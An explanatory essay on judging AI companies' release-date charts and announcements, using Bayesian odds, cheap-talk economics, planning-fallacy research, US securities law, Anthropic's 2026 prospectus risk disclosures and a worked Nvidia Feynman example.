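In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, that reality was moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as the story. At that pace, an event the story placed one year after publication would happen after 13 to 17 months, and one placed at two years would happen after 27 to 34 months. The delay grows the further ahead the forecast looks, so it can be only a month or two at first and most of a year later on.

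The group forecasts capabilities rather than releases. Its main milestone is an AI coder so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. The August forecasts included ranges, which no company chart has done. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with a 10% chance of a date before January 2027 and a 10% chance of one after April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with the 90th percentile in 2070. All three forecasters assumed that companies would move as fast as technically possible. In November the group moved its dates sharply earlier, so even a careful published range can be out of date within three months.

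Among outsiders, only the press and prediction markets regularly forecast when customers could use a named model. The Verge's story on Orion was off by as much as a typical company delay, and the results of the markets on Claude Mythos depended on how their rules were worded. Nobody seems to have published a long, scored record of release-date forecasts by companies or anyone else.

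## How much a chart should change an estimate

Without a long record of how accurate companies' dates have been, readers have to judge for themselves how much a capability projection chart should change their estimate of a release date. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, splits that judgement into two estimates: how likely the release seemed before they saw the chart, and how much more often companies show such a chart when a release is coming than when it isn't.

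The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30 percent means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

### Two illustrations

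The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks a company has a 30 percent chance of releasing its next flagship model within a year. The company then publishes a chart that places the release in that period. Companies like to show growth, so suppose it would publish such a chart 80 percent of the time if the model will ship within the year and 60 percent of the time if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.57, and the probability rises from 30 to 36 percent.

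Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 companies in this position, 30 will ship in time, and 24 of those show the chart. The other 70 won't ship in time, but 42 of them also show it. So of the 66 companies that show the chart, 24 (36 percent) will ship in time.

Suppose instead that the company announces that the model has passed its safety tests and that subscribers will get it next month. If companies make statements like that 60 percent of the time when the model will ship within the year and 5 percent of the time when it won't, the ratio is 12. The odds rise to 5.1 and the probability to 84 percent. The other 16 percent allows for late reversals, such as OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch.

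| Estimate before the evidence | After the chart (ratio 1.33) | After the specific statement (ratio 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 57% |
| 30% | 36% | 84% |
| 60% | 67% | 95% |

When a chart is weak evidence, the starting estimate matters far more than the chart. A forecaster can base the starting estimate on the gaps between earlier generations. If a model is equally likely to arrive in any month and the average wait is W months, the chance that it arrives within a year is 1 − e^(−12/W). The 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 give 34 percent, and the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 give 60 percent. Choosing one gap over the other changes the estimate by 26 percentage points, while the chart in the first example changes it by six or seven.

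The three similar talks in 2024 should count as roughly one piece of evidence, because the speakers were probably working from the same plan. Multiplying the odds by 1.33 once raises a 30 percent estimate to about 36 percent, whereas multiplying for each talk would raise it to 50 percent.

The absence of a chart should also change the estimate. In the first example, the company shows no chart 20 percent of the time when the model will ship and 40 percent of the time when it won't. The ratio is 0.5, so seeing no chart lowers the estimate from 30 to 18 percent. That is a bigger change than a chart would make, although a company may have other reasons not to show one.

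A hit rate, unlike a likelihood ratio, already takes the company's promise into account. If 40 percent of companies' dated promises come true, then a promised release has a 40 percent chance of being on time. A reader who starts from that figure shouldn't raise it because of the same promise.

### Why the ratio may be low

A chart can help a company sign customers, sell shares at a higher price and hire researchers before anyone can tell whether the projected date will hold. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) describe early product announcements as signals that companies direct at customers, investors, competitors and the firms that sell their products. According to *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, a company may falsely announce a product to discourage rivals from developing the same thing.

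Misleading announcements can also cost a company sales, because its own customers may stop buying its current product while they wait for the new one. *Vaporware* (2008) weighed this against the sales that rivals lose, and concluded that a misleading announcement is profitable only for a company with a small market share and a much better product to promise. By that reasoning, Nvidia has more to lose from an over-optimistic date than OpenAI does. A data centre operator who expects a much faster rack next year may put off buying this year's, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber who expects a better model has a reason to keep paying, since the subscription will probably include it.

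Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. The speaker can't credibly report an exact value, only which of several ranges it falls in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the talk can be.

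Suppose a company knows when its model will ship, while the public considers every date in the next 24 months equally likely. The public wants an accurate estimate, and the company wants that estimate to be three months too early. For each side, an error's harm grows with the square of its size. The company can then credibly use only two messages, "soon" for releases up to 18 months away and "later" for the last six months. A sensible listener takes "soon" to mean about nine months and "later" to mean about 21. A company whose model is exactly 18 months away would like the public to expect 15, which is halfway between 9 and 21, so it has no preference between the messages. Any company whose model will ship sooner prefers to say "soon".

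| How much too early the company wants the estimate to be | Ranges it can credibly report (months away) |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 to 12, 12 to 20, 20 to 24 |
| 3 months | 0 to 18, 18 to 24 |
| 6 months or more | None |

The earliest range is always the widest, because every company wants the public to expect its model early. The calculation also assumes that the public understands the company's motives and discounts its claims accordingly. Many headlines about "GPT Next" took the year 2024 at face value, so real audiences can end up with worse estimates than the calculation gives.

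Companies also miss dates without meaning to mislead. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, studied 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. They found that 47 percent arrived more than three months late, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. The sample also seems to contain only products that eventually reached the market, so the share of announcements that failed was probably higher. By the same three-month standard, only three of the 13 scored statements about AI models have failed so far: the one about Claude 3.5 Opus and Musk's two dates for Grok 5. But most of those statements were about releases only a few months away, and several were made when the model was nearly ready.

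The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, despite knowing that similar work ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis to predict when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished while the researchers were keeping records had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of all 37 finished by the date they had called most likely. When the students were asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it could, their average prediction was still only 48.6 days, and about half of the group missed their worst-case dates too.

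A further study by the same researchers covered everyday tasks such as essays and bicycle repairs. Students were 74 percent sure on average that they would finish their academic projects on time, but only 37 percent did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. If companies behave similarly, public scrutiny alone won't make their dates realistic.

To find out why, Buehler and colleagues had another group think aloud while predicting. About 71 percent of the students' remarks concerned their plans for the task, 7 percent concerned past experience, and 3 percent concerned possible obstacles. The bias disappeared in an experiment where the researchers told students to connect relevant past experience to the prediction. A company that plans a launch stage by stage, without considering how long its last launch took, would be making the same mistake.

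Buehler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which professional engineers consistently underestimated the time needed to overhaul equipment at power stations. This evidence is useful because a student's thesis is much simpler than a frontier model, and companies have project managers. *Backward planning*, a later paper, reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. Such optimism lowers a chart's likelihood ratio because planners who sincerely believe in a date will publish it whether or not the product will meet it.

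Biased predictions can still contain information. The correlation between the thesis students' predicted and actual times was 0.77 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), so students who predicted longer times tended to take longer. The average thesis took about 1.6 times as long as predicted, and someone who knew that could have corrected the forecasts fairly well. A company's forecasts would be just as easy to correct if it were late by a similar proportion each time. Musk's dates are harder to use because the overruns for Grok have varied so much.

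The correction can also go too far. Buehler and colleagues found that outside observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish tasks. Someone who automatically adds a year to every date on a chart may be making the same error.

Deadlines were a better guide to finishing times than the students' predictions were. Among the 62 students whose academic projects had an external deadline, the deadline had a correlation of 0.82 with the finishing time but only 0.23 with the prediction. Those projects were due in about 13 days, and the students expected to finish in six but took 11. For an AI company, the equivalent of a deadline might be a contract with a customer, and an outsider who learns of one may be able to estimate the release date better from it than from the chart.

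### Why the ratio may be high

An executive can know whether a training run has finished and how the model scored on its tests, things outsiders usually don't know. This advantage grows as the launch approaches. Early in a project, insiders may know little more than the public. The GPT-4.5 team's estimated completion date, for example, kept moving. By contrast, when Musk said Grok 2 would be released in August 2024, the model was already in fine-tuning, and it was released that month.

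Inside knowledge helps the public only if the company has a reason to report it honestly. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm's *Vaporware* (2010) treats early announcements as cheap talk and shows that concern for reputation can make them partly informative. A company that will need customers to believe its next announcement has a reason not to mislead them now. Mukherjee's *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* argues that vigilant consumers and media outlets increase the later harm to a company that promises a product that doesn't arrive.

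A missed date can be expensive for a publicly traded company. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed deadlines for introducing products. Announcing the delay lowered a company's market value by 5.25 percent on average. Part of that loss reflects the delayed sales, so the penalty for breaking a promise is smaller. The penalty also depends on the speaker. It was evidently not large enough to stop Musk, who has kept giving new dates for Grok 5 after missing the old ones.

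Investors seem to distinguish strong announcements from weak ones. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) found that the stock market valued announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, but ignored easily reversed ones. *The Information Content and the Stock Market's Reaction to New Product Announcements* (Koku, 2009) found that share prices in the computer industry rose after detailed announcements but not after vague ones. Both studies measure investors' reactions, which can be wrong, but they support giving a higher ratio to a named product with a specification and a quarter than to a bar labelled "GPT Next", which OpenAI disowned with a single statement to the press.

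Suppliers and partners give a company another reason to be accurate. Patel and colleagues say that one of the main reasons Nvidia announced its Kyber rack so early was to prepare the supply chain. Kyber's processors fill the whole rack, so a data centre needs separate racks for power, cooling and switches. Other firms have to design the building and equipment around this layout. If Nvidia gave those firms a false date, its racks could sit in warehouses until there was power for them.

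Economic theory supports trusting dates given for this purpose. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, explains that a speaker can communicate everything they know to a listener with the same interests, but nothing to one with directly opposed interests. Nvidia and its suppliers have nearly the same interests. But Nvidia probably loses more if a supplier is three months late than if it is three months early, so Nvidia has some reason to name the earliest date it can defend. An honest date can also be wrong, as the reported delay to Kyber suggests.

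### What "illustrative" and "forward-looking" mean in law

Companies put warnings on projections partly because of securities law. In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour that can protect companies when investors sue over a forecast that turned out wrong. The Act's definition of a forward-looking statement includes management's plans and objectives for its products, so a dated product roadmap can qualify.

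The Act protects companies in two main ways. First, a company is protected if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors that could make the result differ. Second, an investor's case fails without proof that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that either protection is enough, so adequate warnings can protect even a company that doubted its own date. A speaker on stage can use the first protection by saying that the forecast is forward-looking and that results could differ materially, and by pointing the audience to a document that lists the risks.

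Congress did not intend boilerplate such as "actual results may differ," which could apply to any product, to count as a meaningful warning. A warning that a new rack depends on a 78-layer circuit board that suppliers may be unable to make in volume is far more useful to a court and to someone estimating the release date.

The safe harbour reduces the consequences of getting a forecast wrong. Duke University's *Cheap talk models* (2025), a set of course slides, uses managers' earnings forecasts as an example where the penalty for lying may be fairly low because of this protection. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most real communication on a scale between talk with no penalty for lying and claims that the listener can verify. A forecast inside the safe harbour is nearer the no-penalty end. But listed companies use the "forward-looking" label so routinely that readers can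 learn almost nothing from it about any one date.

The Act can protect forecasts such as "We expect to ship in 2027," but not statements about the past or present such as "the model has finished training," which is already true or false when the executive says it. An executive therefore takes a bigger legal risk by lying about a finished training run than by naming an optimistic release year, which is another reason to give statements about the past or present a higher ratio.

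The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can still take action. It covers only companies that already have to file regular reports with the SEC. Nvidia is one, but OpenAI was not when Nagasaki showed the "GPT Next" slide in Japan. The safe harbour also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public.

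Private companies are still subject to the rules against fraud when they sell shares. If an investor sues one over a forecast, the company can invoke "bespeaks caution", an older judge-made doctrine under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. The Act does not define "illustrative". Labeling a chart that way might help a company argue that no reasonable investor would have relied on it, but the label doesn't identify any risk.

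### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

The safe harbour for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026 and revised it on 10 November in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Press accounts of the filing mention no chart or dated forecast of its future models' capabilities.

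The closest those accounts come to a capability projection is a strategy with no date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the core business plan as recursive self-improvement and noted Anthropic's claim that it would lose to rivals without it. Anthropic also described recursive self-improvement to investors as a risk. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a similar warning, that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

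These warnings suggest that faster research could bring a release forward, but also that a model the company can't evaluate in time might have to wait. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*, an earlier draft also said that competition pushes Anthropic to keep releasing more capable models, and that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training that researchers may not notice until after release. If Anthropic can miss abilities in a model it has already trained, its projections for models that don't yet exist must be even less certain.

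Anthropic warned investors not to extrapolate its revenue growth, writing, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates," as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But on its website, the company had forecast that AI systems could handle weeks-long tasks in 2027 if the recent trend continued. The safe harbour for forward-looking statements doesn't cover first share sales, which gives any company a reason to keep such forecasts out of its prospectus.

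SpaceX, which owns xAI, also filed a prospectus. Boston 25 News compared SpaceX's 38-page risk section with Anthropic's 93-page one, but that comparison doesn't show whether SpaceX projected the abilities of future Grok models.

A company may also go quiet because of share-sale rules. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in two short paragraphs that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing. It did so under Rule 135, which limits such notices to a few basic facts about the offering. A company in that position may stop publishing charts on its lawyers' advice. Its silence should then lower an estimate much less than in the first illustration, where companies kept quiet mainly because they had nothing to ship.

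### A procedure for reading a chart

A reader can work through a chart in seven steps, leaving the arithmetic until last.

1. Find out what the vertical axis measures. If it has no unit, ignore the height of the bars and use only the dates.
2. Identify the baseline behind the multiplier, and check that the company counted both products in the same way.
3. Write down the event that would make the date correct, such as "any paying customer can use it". If the label could fit several products, the date is nearly impossible to miss and therefore tells you little.
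4. Count the lead time to the last day that would satisfy the date, and list the stages still to come.
5. Look up the speaker's earlier dates, using the first date given for each product, and consider who the speaker was trying to persuade.
6. Read the label for specific risks. "Illustrative" and "forward-looking" should barely change the estimate, but a statement that the company has no schedule should remove most of the weight you gave the date.
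7. Start from the base rate for similar products and adjust for the chart. A ratio between 1 and 1.5 is reasonable for a vague chart, and one of 10 or more for a specific statement about a launch weeks away.

Feynman, Nvidia's generation after next, is an example with a date that is still open. Nvidia's chart puts it in 2028, and a reader might define the event as production shipments to customers by 31 December of that year, just over two years away. The height of the bar doesn't matter for this question. Nvidia's three main generations since 2023 all arrived in or close to the year it first gave. A common rule of thumb for such a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives four successes out of five, or 80 percent.

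That figure already reflects Nvidia's habit of publishing roadmaps, so the chart should not raise it. Nvidia's November 2026 statement that its roadmap was "on track" is weak evidence, because the company would probably have said the same during a modest delay. The reported trouble with Kyber makes the date less likely, especially if Feynman needs the same rack. An estimate of about 70 percent seems reasonable, and a working Kyber rack at a customer's site would be a good reason to raise it.
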